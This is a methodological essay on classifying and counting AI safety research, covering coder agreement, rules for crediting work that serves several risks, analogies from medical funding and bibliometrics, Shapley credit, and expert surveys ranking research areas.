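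Silva found that safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11 percent of safety papers, against 78 percent of ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the coding rules, under which an abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk did not count as mentioning harm to people.

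#### What the agreement figures mean

To check the labels, Silva had a model from a different family label samples of the same papers, using the same prompts. The simplest way to compare two coders is to take the percentage of papers to which they give the same label. This can mislead, because two coders who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

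kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The correction can be large. On three of Silva's labels the models agreed equally often, yet the kappas are far apart. The chance agreement in the table is worked out from the published figures, so it is approximate:

| Label | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
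|---|---|---|---|
| Group of subdomains | 85% | 12% | 0.83 |
| Mentions harm to people or social groups | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Concern is central enough to keep the paper | 85% | 72% | 0.46 |

When two coders choose among many groups, they rarely pick the same one by chance, so 85 percent agreement is impressive. Whether to keep a paper is a yes-or-no question, and both models usually answered yes, so chance explains much of their agreement. For that label, kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or 0.46, which researchers conventionally call moderate. Agreement was much higher on the first screen, where the models made the same keep-or-drop decision on 98 percent of papers, with a kappa of 0.89.

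Silva gives two reasons to trust the weakest label more than its kappa suggests. First, kappa can fall sharply when one answer dominates, even if coders seldom disagree. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that avoids this problem, was 0.79. Second, one of the study's authors read the papers on which the two models disagreed and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases.

These are fair points, but they don't establish how accurate the labels are. The human reader saw only disagreements, so papers that both models mislabelled in the same way went unnoticed. Both models also worked from the same definitions. Their high agreement shows that models can apply those definitions consistently, but someone with other definitions might get very different results.

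### How much depends on the definition of safety

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had already classified papers from many of the same conferences. They wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, kept papers that matched at least one keyword, and had a language model remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers.

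Silva matched 4,317 papers across the two studies and compared the labels. For ethics they agreed well, with 81 percent of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers getting the same label from Silva's first screen. For safety they mostly disagreed:

| Silva's label | Share of Roytburg and Miller's 1,882 safety papers |
|---|---|
| General machine learning | 32.1% |
| Reliability and explainability | 31.0% |
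| AI safety | 27.3% |
| AI ethics | 9.6% |

Silva attributes the difference to scope. Roytburg and Miller counted robustness, uncertainty and verification as safety, while Silva classed work on ordinary or narrow systems as reliability. Silva says readers who prefer the broader definition can add the reliability class to safety, but this raises the match only to 58 percent, because Silva classed nearly a third of the papers as general machine learning. Silva says these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning, where a system learns to avoid actions it has little data about.

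Either study's choice of what to count can be reasonable, depending on the risk. Someone worried about a self-driving car misreading a road sign should count robustness research on image classifiers, while someone worried about AI takeover may not want to. The two studies show that "the number of safety papers" means little without a definition, and that combining one study's total with another's share for a topic may mix different bodies of research.

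### Is only 1.3 percent of safety research about catastrophic risk?

Silva reports that 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, are about catastrophic risk, and calls this surprising because researchers justify the field by such risks. A reader could easily take the figure as proof that safety researchers ignore the dangers they talk about.

The 28 papers are those whose primary subdomain is scheming and deception (14), dangerous-capability evaluations (11), control (2) or biorisk (1). The count leaves out interpretability, with 761 papers, and red-teaming, with 422. Yet Silva defines the entire safety class as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. By that definition, all 2,182 papers have some connection to these dangers. The share depends on how much of this shared work one admits:

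| What counts as research on catastrophic risk | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Silva's four subdomains | 28 | 1.3% |
| The four plus red-teaming | 450 | 20.6% |
| The four plus interpretability | 789 | 36.2% |
| The four plus red-teaming and interpretability | 1,211 | 55.5% |
| All of these plus alignment training | 1,609 | 73.7% |
| The whole safety class | 2,182 | 100% |

The lower rows count too many papers. Many red-teaming papers probably deal with insults or other everyday harmful content. Silva's rules also put interpretability under safety whenever it gives general insight into how models work, even toy models, so some of those 761 papers may have only a speculative connection to any catastrophe.

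The top row is too strict because each paper gets only one label. For example, a paper might test whether jailbreaks can get a model to explain how to make a pathogen. That paper is about both red-teaming and biorisk, but it appears in the table only once, and the coder may well have labelled it red-teaming. A count of one biorisk paper in six years therefore means that one paper had biorisk as its *main* topic.

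A few labelling errors can also change a small count a lot. If the model mislabelled 1 percent of the other 2,154 papers, and those papers belonged in the four subdomains, the count would rise from 28 to about 50. Silva reports agreement for groups of subdomains but not for single ones, and all four are in the same group as safeguards and several other topics. So the good agreement on groups can't show whether the models agreed on what counts as control and what counts as a safeguard.

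The choice of conferences also affects the count. Silva left out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where researchers often publish tests of dangerous capabilities. Silva found two control papers in six years of conferences, while the Shallow Review, which includes preprints and blog posts, lists 22 control outputs in one year.

#### The case for a narrow definition

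Silva deliberately used a narrow definition of safety, and wanted to know what falls inside and outside it. Some AI safety research agendas use a similar definition, as do AI companies in the policies that determine which risks they must act on. Putting reliability in a separate class also keeps ordinary improvements in model performance from being counted as safety research.

These are good reasons for Silva's purpose, but they support only the choice of 2,182 papers as the safety class, not the step from 2,182 to 28. The definition also creates a problem for a mapping, because Silva's class mostly leaves out systemic risks, which the *International AI Safety Report* includes. The column for structural risks would therefore be nearly empty before anyone had labelled a paper. Silva's findings about race don't depend on the 1.3 percent figure.

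A few days of reading could narrow the range of 1.3 to 55.5 percent to a usable one. A coder could read 100 papers drawn at random from the 1,183 on red-teaming and interpretability and count how many address a catastrophic risk. If 30 did, to take a made-up number, the share in the whole group would probably lie between 21 and 39 percent. Together with the original 28 papers, that would put research on catastrophic risk at between 13 and 22 percent of safety papers.

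### Labels that come in degrees

A yes-or-no label loses information about papers that fall in between. Roytburg and Miller kept some of it by giving each paper a score, the number of safety keywords divided by the total number of safety and ethics keywords. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They labelled papers with scores between 0 and 1 as mixed, which came to 9.5 percent of papers. The score is easy to compute and anyone can check it, but one passing mention of "fairness" is enough for a pure safety paper to be labelled mixed.

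A more elaborate method comes from finance. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, wanted to know whether news about different AI risks affects share prices, and so had to connect news to risks. Shen used a statistical model to find recurring topics in 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles and kept the 14 topics that clearly concerned AI risk. The next step was to compare each topic with the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository:

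1. A language model turns the topic's 50 most typical words into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and does the same for the definition of each subdomain.
2. The similarity between the two lists gives a raw score for each pair of topic and subdomain.
3. Shen replaces the topic's words with random words that are about as common, repeats this 5,000 times, and checks how far the real score exceeds the random ones. This removes similarity that comes only from general vocabulary.
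4. A formula converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and sets the weights of weak matches to zero.

One topic, about elections, government policy and online platforms, had 36 percent of its weight on misinformation, 34 percent on socioeconomic and environmental harm, and 30 percent on malicious use. Labelling it only as misinformation would have left out almost two-thirds of its weight.

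The same approach could label thousands of abstracts without anyone reading them, but Shen's results show its weakness. The Repository's domain for AI system safety, which includes AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, got zero weight from every topic. Yet the sample contained articles such as one about a leading AI scientist's fear of human extinction. The misinformation measure rose mostly with news about AI regulation, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, because the weights reflected policy language more than falsehoods.

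Text similarity would probably work less well on research abstracts than on news. An interpretability abstract uses many words like "features" and "activations", which resemble the Repository's definition of a lack of transparency but have little in common with its definition of weapons. Text similarity would therefore miss that a probe can help block requests for weapons advice. It is better suited to suggesting labels for a human coder to check.

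### A protocol for labelling

The coders should first write rules that state the unit to be counted, the sources and search terms, the dates, and a definition of each risk, with examples of papers that fall just inside and just outside it. They should settle these rules before they see any totals, because they may be tempted to widen a definition if the total for a favourite topic is low. When a case comes up that the rules don't cover, they should add a rule and recheck the earlier papers it affects.

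**Stated aim and actual use need separate columns.** The stated aim is the risk that the researchers say they want to reduce, which a coder can usually find in the abstract or introduction. Actual use is what somebody has done with the result, which may only become clear from later papers or a company's safety reports. Three invented papers show how the columns can differ:

| Paper | Stated aim | Actual use |
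|---|---|---|
| A probe that detects when a model is lying | Misalignment | A company retrains it to flag malicious users, which reduces misuse |
| A new set of jailbreak prompts | Misuse | A company uses them to strengthen its classifiers, which reduces misuse |
| A theory of how features form in a toy model | Misalignment | None so far |

A mapping based only on stated aims would list the first paper under misalignment and miss its use in addressing misuse. Mapping only by actual use would leave out the third paper and most other basic research. Checking actual use takes time, so coders can check a random sample and label the rest by stated aim.

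Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh made a related distinction by coding the risks a paper addresses separately from the methods it proposes. Papers that engaged seriously with both safety and ethics addressed discrimination more often than the rest of their collection did, but proposed methods for making systems fairer less often. These differences weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but they fit the suspicion that a paper which mentions a risk often contributes little towards reducing it.

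**Coders should be able to give a paper several labels.** They should answer "yes", "no" or "unclear" for each risk separately instead of choosing the best fit. The counting rule should set how much of the paper to credit to each risk, because a coder who does both tasks at once will tend to drop the weaker labels to keep the totals tidy. A limit on the number of labels, such as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's limit of three, discourages coders from applying every label. But a limit can also exclude risks that the paper does help with, so the rules should instead require a reason for each label.

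**Two coders should work independently, at least on a sample.** One can be a language model, which makes it practical to label thousands of papers. The other should be a person, since two models with the same prompt may make the same mistakes. The sample should include papers that the first screen rejected, so that the coders can catch any it wrongly excluded. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also shuffled the order of the papers and the categories, so that a tired coder wouldn't favour whatever came first on the list.

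The coders should calculate their agreement before they discuss any cases. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored how papers engage with the other field and compared their scores with a language model's, which gave kappas of 0.48 and 0.38. They then read the model's reasons and changed their scores where they found the reasons justified, which raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62. Such revisions can improve the final labels, but only the first two kappas measure independent agreement.

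**A mapping should report coder agreement for each label**, because an overall figure can hide a label that coders apply inconsistently. Suppose two coders check 200 papers for biorisk. Both say yes to 4 papers, each says yes to 3 more that the other rejects, and both say no to the remaining 190. They agree on 97 percent of all the papers but on only 4 of the 10 that either coder marked as biorisk, and the kappa is 0.56. If one coder's labels were used to claim that biorisk gets 3.5 percent of the research, that claim would rest on 7 papers, 3 of which the other coder rejected.

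If agreement on a label is poor, the coders can clarify its definition and test it on papers they haven't yet seen. If agreement is still poor, they can merge the label with a neighbouring one, or keep it and report its count as a range. For biorisk, the range would run from the 4 papers that both coders accepted to the 10 that at least one accepted.

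## Counting work that serves several risks

Coders will label many research items with two or three risks, and an analyst then has to convert those labels into amounts of work. If ten people spend a year building tests relevant to both misuse and misalignment, the analyst can credit ten researcher-years to one of the two risks, ten to each, or five to each. This choice can determine which risk looks neglected.

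### Four counting rules

In the formulas below, *e* is the effort spent on an agenda, measured in researcher-years, papers or money, and *n* is the number of risks the agenda serves.

| Rule | Amount credited to a risk | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Single counting | Sum of *e* over the agendas that have this as their main risk | What do researchers mainly work on? |
| Full counting | Sum of *e* over all agendas that serve the risk | How much work bears on this risk? |
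| Equal split | Sum of *e* ÷ *n* over all agendas that serve the risk | How does the total divide if nothing is known about each agenda's priorities? |
| Weighted split | Sum of *e* × *w* over all agendas that serve the risk | How does the total divide, given what is known about those priorities? |

The weight *w* is the share of an agenda's effort that the coder assigns to the risk, and each agenda's weights add up to 1. Equal and weighted splits are both forms of fractional counting. Single counting is a weighted split that gives one risk a weight of 1 and the others 0. The amounts under these three rules therefore always add up to the total effort. Under full counting, they do so only if every agenda serves just one risk.

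### An invented portfolio

Suppose a field spends 100 researcher-years as follows. Oversight here means methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks people can't check unaided, and structural research means the study of how AI affects institutions.

| Agenda | Researcher-years | Risks it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 30 | Misalignment, misuse |
| Evaluations | 30 | Misalignment, misuse, structural risks |
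| Robustness | 20 | Misalignment, misuse |
| Oversight | 15 | Misalignment |
| Structural research | 5 | Structural risks |

Suppose that for single counting, the coder files interpretability under misalignment, and evaluations and robustness under misuse. For the weighted split, the coder reads a sample of papers and assigns 70 percent of interpretability to misalignment and 30 percent to misuse. The coder splits evaluations into 40 percent misalignment, 50 percent misuse and 10 percent structural risks, and robustness into 25 percent misalignment and 75 percent misuse.

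| Rule | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural risks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single counting | 45 | 50 | 5 | 100 |
| Full counting | 95 | 80 | 35 | 210 |
| Equal split | 50 | 35 | 15 | 100 |
| Weighted split | 53 | 39 | 8 | 100 |

Under an equal split, for example, misalignment gets half of interpretability (15), a third of evaluations (10), half of robustness (10) and all of oversight (15), for a total of 50.

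Misuse comes first under single counting and second under the other rules. Its lead depends on where the coder files evaluations. If they go under misalignment, single counting gives 75 for misalignment, 20 for misuse and 5 for structural risks, instead of 45, 50 and 5. The figure for structural risks varies even more across the rules, from 5 to 35. People who disagree about whether the field neglects structural risks can therefore each cite a figure that supports their view, even though the figures describe the same people doing the same work.

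Each full count is meant to be read on its own, so the counts can correctly sum to 210. Of the 100 researcher-years, 95 bear on misalignment and 80 bear on misuse. Dividing the counts by 210 to make them add up to 100 is a mistake, because the results of 45, 38 and 17 look like shares of the research but are shares of the links between research and risks. A year of evaluations enters the sum three times and a year of oversight only once, so oversight makes up 15 percent of the effort but 7 percent of the links.

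Full counts for two risks can't be added together, because agendas that serve both would be counted twice. To get the combined total for misuse and structural risks, a reader has to go back to the agendas and count each one once, which gives 85 researcher-years instead of 115.

#### Limits without weights

A coder who distrusts all weights can still calculate limits for each risk. Any split gives a risk at least its dedicated work and at most its full count. Misalignment therefore gets between 15 and 95 researcher-years, misuse between 0 and 80, and structural risks between 5 and 35. The three can't all reach their upper limits at once. For example, if misalignment gets 95, misuse gets 0 and structural risks get 5.

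These limits are wide because 80 of the 100 researcher-years are shared work. Still, no choice of weights gives structural risks more than 35, so misalignment and misuse together always get at least 65. But the limits don't determine which of any two risks gets more researcher-years. A coder who puts interpretability and robustness under misuse, and evaluations under structural risks, gets 15 for misalignment, 50 for misuse and 35 for structural risks.

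With modest assumptions, a coder can rank two risks without choosing exact weights. Suppose the coder assumes only that at least half of interpretability concerns misalignment and at most a fifth of evaluations concerns structural risks. Misalignment then gets at least 30 and structural risks at most 11, so misalignment certainly gets more.

#### How the risk list changes an equal split

One fault of equal split is that its totals depend on how the risks are divided into columns. Suppose somebody replaces the misuse column with two, biological attacks and cyberattacks, and all the research on misuse serves both. Interpretability now serves three risks instead of two, so it contributes 10 researcher-years to misalignment instead of 15. The same happens with evaluations and robustness. Misalignment's total falls from 50 to 39 and the combined total for misuse rises from 35 to 48, although the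 research is the same.

Dividing a risk into more subdivisions moves credit towards it. Splitting effort first among the broad categories, and then among each category's subdivisions, prevents this. Full counting also avoids the problem for misalignment, whose total stays at 95 however many columns misuse has.

### Recounting the Shallow Review's tags

Real research resembles the invented portfolio. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* tags agendas with the alignment problems each would help solve if it succeeded, and describes the tags as a best guess. The problems come from a 2023 list by David Dalrymple (known online as davidad). The review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the number of agendas for each of the 13 problems. These are full counts and add up to 128.

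The 128 tags belong to 59 of the review's 74 agendas. Sixteen agendas have one tag, 25 have two, 14 have three and four have five, so the average tagged agenda enters the full count 2.2 times. That is enough information for an equal split, in which an agenda with three tags gives a third of itself to each problem:

| Alignment problem | Full count | Equal split | Agendas with no other tag |
|---|---|---|---|
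| Goals learned in training carry over wrongly to new situations | 29 | 13.5 | 4 |
| A superintelligent system can deceive human supervisors | 26 | 12.4 | 2 |
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 | 13.1 | 7 |
| A superintelligent system can hack software supervisors | 13 | 6.2 | 1 |
| A contained system might escape | 8 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Systems with different goals all seek power and self-preservation | 8 | 2.8 | 0 |
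| Systems have reason to resist correction | 6 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Someone else deploys an unsafe system first | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |

The other five problems together have 11 tags, which count as 3.3 agendas under equal split. One of these problems, that plans for preventing a catastrophe may be too complex for people to understand, has no agendas.

Splitting each agenda's credit equally among its tags moves the specification of values from third place to second, ahead of deception. Seven agendas, including work on written constitutions for models, have only the values tag, while deception usually shares an agenda with another problem. Lower in the ranking, resistance to correction gets less credit than the danger that someone else deploys first, even though it has twice as many agendas.

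These counts don't support a strong claim about which risk ranks second, because the gap between values and deception is less than one agenda and 15 agendas have no tags. Control is one of the untagged agendas, and if the team had tagged it with deception alone, deception would be second again.

The untagged agendas account for 167 of the 772 outputs that the review lists under agendas, more than a fifth. They include capability evaluations, with 34 outputs, and tests of models' knowledge of how to make biological or chemical weapons. A missing tag may only mean that nobody filled in the field, but a reader who took it to mean "no effect" would conclude that this research helps with none of the 13 problems.

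#### Changing the unit or the list

Splitting each agenda equally among its problems gives sparse coding the same weight as the learning-theoretic agenda, which has far fewer outputs. Both have three tags, so each adds a third of an agenda to each of its problems. Splitting each agenda's outputs instead puts deception back in second place. Of the 605 outputs under tagged agendas, 163 go to goals that carry over wrongly, 134 to deception and 129 to values. These figures are approximate because the review lists some outputs under more than one agenda.

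Changing the list of problems has a larger effect. Nine of the 13 agendas tagged with hacking software supervisors are also tagged with deceiving human supervisors. Merged into one problem called "evading oversight", they would cover 30 agendas and overtake goals that carry over wrongly, which has 29. Under equal split the lead would be wider, at 17.9 to 14.0.

The finding that research is concentrated is safer than the ranking. Of the original 13 problems, the three largest get 62 percent of the tags, 66 percent of the agendas when each agenda is split equally among its problems, and 70 percent of the outputs. These shares describe only what the agendas would help with if they succeeded, and the tags include no estimate of how likely that is.

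### How medical research funders count

Governments and charities have faced the same problem for decades, because one medical project can address several diseases. American and British funders have chosen opposite rules for counting such projects.

#### Full counting at the National Institutes of Health

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, counts a project's full cost in every category where the project appears. In its example, software that matches project descriptions to lists of terms could place an imaginary project called "Depression in older men with diabetes" under depression, aging, mental health and diabetes. NIH says that leaving the project out of any of the four would make that category's list incomplete, and that there is no accurate and uniform way to divide the cost among them.

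Amounts counted under this rule can't be added together. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2025) covers 327 categories, and some are entirely inside others, as breast cancer is inside cancer. According to GAO's *National Institutes of Health*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, the average project falls into five or six categories. Adding up all the categories would therefore give several times what NIH spends on the projects, and would still leave out the 3 to 5 percent of projects that are in no category.

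NIH publishes the list of projects behind each total, which partly fixes this. A reader who wants the combined spending on depression and diabetes can merge the two lists and remove the duplicates. A mapping of AI safety research should include the same kind of list, because readers can't remove duplicates from totals alone.

Full counting also requires coders to decide what is relevant. NIH includes basic research in a category only when the two are directly and closely related. Research on the blood-brain barrier, which keeps many substances in the blood from reaching the brain, affects drug delivery, cancer treatment and infections, but a project on it might not be counted in every category that later benefits. Similarly, a coder who accepts speculative links between research and risks will count basic interpretability research under several risks, while a stricter coder may count it under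 none.

#### Equal split in the United Kingdom

British funders use the Health Research Classification System. Coders give each award up to five health categories, such as infection or stroke, and separate codes for the type of research, such as prevention. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration's *UK Health Research Analysis 2022* (2023) splits a £10,000 award with two health categories and two types of research into four lines of £2,500, one for each combination. Rentel, Simpson and Davé (2021) also split awards equally among health categories in *A 10-year impact assessment of the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation (EME) programme*, which covers a single funding programme.

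The advantage is that the parts add up to the total. The 2022 analysis divided £2.79 billion from 18,023 awards without counting any money twice. The funders could therefore compare each category's share of spending with its share of the country's burden of disease, which NIH's totals don't allow.

The split is more precise than the evidence supports. Nothing about a study of sexually transmitted disease shows that exactly half of it concerns infection and half reproductive health. The codes also record only the central aim of an award, not every possible use of the results. The UK Clinical Research Collaboration describes the outcome as an indicator of the research's "centre of gravity", and warns that changes in how funders assign codes could affect apparent trends. This warning is relevant now because software codes roughly half of the awards.

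Research that applies to all diseases goes into its own category, Generic Health Relevance, so that coders don't have to divide basic cell biology among 19 categories. But this category has become the largest, with 24.8 percent of the spending against 16.8 percent for cancer. The analysis therefore can't show which diseases could benefit from about a quarter of the spending.

The invented portfolio could have a generic row too. Only evaluations serve all three risks, so their 30 researcher-years would go there. Splitting the rest equally would leave 40 for misalignment, 25 for misuse and 5 for structural risks. A generic row shows how much of the research is general, which the other rules don't show, so I don't think it is evasive.

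 A generic row at least makes that visible.

Carter, Sherbon and Viney (2016), in *United Kingdom health research analyses and the benefits of shared data*, explain that the designers of the British system deliberately kept the number of codes small to suit national strategy. This makes the data less detailed. Alzheimer's disease, for instance, is counted within a broad neurological category, and separating it out would take a great deal of staff time. A short list also makes it more tolerable to split an award equally among its codes. An award seldom needs many of the 21 health categories, whereas the average project would be split into fifths or sixths under NIH's 327.

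### Aid and bibliometrics

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has donor governments grade each aid project against objectives such as gender equality or adaptation to climate change, instead of dividing the aid among the objectives. A donor marks a project 2 if the objective is a principal reason for it, 1 if the objective is significant but secondary, and 0 if the project doesn't target it. One project can be marked 1 or 2 for several objectives.

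The marks preserve the difference between a main purpose and a side benefit, which full counting loses, but they don't show how much of a project's money to count toward each purpose. If a $10 million irrigation project is marked 1 for climate adaptation, one donor may report the whole $10 million as climate aid and another only a fixed share, such as 40%, so their totals aren't comparable.

A coder can grade AI safety research in the same way. Suppose that, in the invented portfolio, interpretability has misuse as a secondary objective, robustness has misalignment, evaluations have structural risks, and every other link is principal. Counting secondary links at 40 percent gives 83 for misalignment, 62 for misuse and 17 for structural risks. These sum to 162 because the percentages discount weaker links rather than divide each agenda among the risks. An agenda can be fully relevant to two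 risks, and the coder can record a third link as weaker without reducing the first two.

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has a similar problem with papers written by researchers from several countries. If researchers in Kenya, Norway and Japan write a paper together, full counting gives each country one paper and fractional counting gives each a third. Full counting favours countries and fields with many joint papers. Equal fractions avoid this but don't reflect how much each country contributed, so a country whose researcher ran one test gets as much credit as the country whose researcher designed the study.

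The comparison with AI safety is limited. Authors' contributions add up to the whole paper, even if nobody knows the proportions, but there is no reason why a paper's usefulness for different risks should add up to one paper.

### Why shared work has no true shares

A finding used against one risk can still be used against another. For example, the same probes can catch either malicious users or deceptive models. Splitting a finding between risks treats it like money, which can be spent only once.

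Economists call the underlying difficulty a joint cost. A farmer who keeps sheep gets both wool and meat, and no amount of bookkeeping will reveal how much of the grass was for the wool. Some costs do belong to one product, such as the shearer's wages. Research has the same structure. Imagine a team that spends six researcher-years developing a better way to train probes, two more collecting examples of malicious requests, and one more collecting examples of deception by models:

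| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Saved if the team drops this risk | 2 | 1 |
| Needed if the team works on this risk alone | 8 | 7 |

The project takes nine researcher-years. Two go only to misuse work and one only to misalignment work, and records of the team's time could confirm both figures. The remaining six serve both risks, and better records wouldn't help divide them, so any split is a convention. Splitting them three and three would also mislead a manager who used the result to plan cuts, because misuse work would appear to take five researcher-years, but dropping it would free only two.

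Splitting shared work between risks is only partly arbitrary, because some work that looks shared is actually several separate jobs under one name. Weights can describe those jobs accurately. For example, if the members of an evaluation team spend three days a week on hacking tests and two on tests for deception, a 60 to 40 split is accurate. The split is arbitrary only for work that is still shared after the coder has separated such jobs.

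Full counting can make every risk look well covered. Misuse has 80 researcher-years in the invented portfolio but no dedicated work, so perhaps nobody is collecting examples of malicious requests or talking to the police. If the interpretability researchers lost interest in misuse, its count would fall from 80 to 50 without anyone deciding to cut it. Splitting the count is a poor fix, because the 35 researcher-years that misuse gets under an equal split are all shared work too. It is better to print both the dedicated work and the full count for each risk, which are 0 and 80 for misuse and 15 and 95 for misalignment. A split is worth adding when a comparison needs shares that sum to 100, as long as the reader can see the splitting rule and its limits.

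### Dividing a risk reduction among agendas

All these rules divide an agenda's effort among risks. A funder may instead want to divide a reduction in one risk among the agendas that produced it. In a mapping with agendas as rows and risks as columns, the first task works along a row and the second works down a column. The results can be very different because an agenda may take a lot of effort and achieve little.

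For example, a monitoring agenda alone might cut the chance of a catastrophe by 4 percentage points, and a red-teaming agenda alone might cut it by 6. Together they might cut it by 14, because red teams find attacks that the monitors miss and engineers then improve the monitors.

Crediting each agenda with the reduction lost when it is removed can count the same benefit twice. Without monitoring, the reduction falls from 14 points to 6, so monitoring gets a credit of 8. Without red-teaming, it falls to 4, so red-teaming gets 10. The credits add up to 18, more than the whole reduction, because 4 of the 14 points depend on both agendas and are included in both credits.

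The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, avoids this double counting. It imagines the agendas arriving one after another, records what each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

| Order of arrival | Monitoring adds | Red-teaming adds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring first | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Red-teaming first | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| **Average** | **6** | **8** | **14** |

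With two agendas, the Shapley method credits each with what it achieves alone, plus half the difference between their combined effect and the sum of their separate effects. It also works for agendas that duplicate each other. If monitoring and red-teaming together cut the risk by only 8 points, because they mostly catch the same problems, the removal credits would be 2 and 4, which add up to 6. The Shapley credits would be 3 and 5, which add up to the full 8.

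Shapley credits are the only ones that meet four conditions: they add up to the total, agendas that contribute equally get equal credit, an agenda that never adds anything gets none, and the credits for two separate reductions can be added together. That makes them attractive for sharing out praise or prize money. They are less suitable for deciding what to fund. If a funder could spend the monitoring budget on something else that cuts the risk by 7 points, comparing that with monitoring's Shapley credit of 6 would favor the switch. But ending monitoring would raise the risk by 8 points, so the switch would increase the risk overall, provided that the alternative doesn't depend on monitoring or red-teaming.

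The credits also depend on how the work is divided into agendas. Suppose that red-teaming consists of two teams, one that finds attacks and one that reproduces them, and that neither achieves anything without the other. Counting them as separate agendas raises their combined credit to 8.67 points, or 4.33 each, and lowers monitoring's from 6 to 5.33, even though the work is the same. Since the Shallow Review's team split and merged agendas as they wrote, applying the method to their list would run into this problem.

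A larger obstacle is getting the estimates. Two agendas require three, one for the effect of each alone and one for both together. Ten agendas require 1,023, one for every possible combination. For catastrophes that have never happened, each estimate would have to come from expert judgment. A funder making a particular decision needs far fewer. To decide whether to keep funding monitoring, the funder only needs to estimate the risk with and without it, given everything else that is likely to continue.

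## Asking experts about research areas and resources directly

A funder who distrusts labels and counting rules can ask experts which research deserves more money. Surveys that only rate risks don't provide this information. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel which mitigations work or how tractable each risk is, and suggest a separate Delphi study on those questions. Other surveys have covered research areas or resources directly.

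### Rating 105 research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 people between December 2024 and March 2025, and 53 took part, about half of them academics. Each respondent picked the categories they knew from a list of 20, then said how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area in those categories, on a scale from 1 to 5:

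- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage).
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. Multiplying favours areas that do fairly well on both questions, so 4 and 4 beats 5 and 3. These areas came out on top:

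| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Evaluations for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
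| Evaluations for cyberattacks | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Metrics and evaluations for interacting agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Security of interacting agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |

The experts preferred testing and monitoring to theory. Mathematical work on why deep learning succeeds ended up near the bottom.

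Experts rated some areas as important but hard to advance with $10 million. Access control, which limits who can reach a model's weights and how, scored 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability, and so ranked 44th. Securing the supply chain for hardware and software scored 4.57 and 3.00. A government with a billion dollars should assess these areas separately, because their low promise scores partly reflect the size of the hypothetical grant.

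#### What a handful of ratings does to a ranking

Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all of them gave it the top score of 5. If one of them had answered 4, the area's promise score would have dropped by 1.42 points, to 19.83, and it would have come third. If that person had answered 3, it would have come sixth. The area on hidden abilities had 16 ratings, the most of any, and its score would change by only 0.27 points if one person changed their importance rating by a point.

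The areas received 546 assessments, an average of 5.2 each. Evaluations for weapons, deception and cyberattacks all belong to one category, so ratings from the same three or four people probably put all three in the top five. Respondents may also favour their own fields, and the survey can't correct for this because different people rated different areas. O'Brien and colleagues say readers should treat the results as directional. I trust the general preference for evaluations and monitoring, which appears in many of the areas that more people rated, but not the exact order.

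The ranking also leaves out 29 areas because two or fewer people answered one of the questions. These include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. One of them is "methods for mitigating power concentration in AI", so the ranking doesn't cover technical work on a risk that the Delphi panel put among the five most severe.

The ranking also doesn't show which risks the leading areas would reduce. The importance question covers any severe harm from AI, so an expert who gives agent monitoring a 5 may be thinking of criminals who misuse agents, or of agents that turn against their operators. Disagreements are hard to interpret for the same reason. Seven experts rated the importance of analysing features and circuits inside models, and their ratings had the highest variance of any importance ratings the survey reports. They may have disagreed about whether the method works,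 or about how much its main target, misalignment, matters.

#### How the formula changes the winners

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, also asked experts about possible work directly, but used more inputs. Fourteen workshop participants rated the importance of 68 projects in AI security, and seven other experts rated the effort each would take. Researchers then counted the existing efforts on each project and calculated:

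cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

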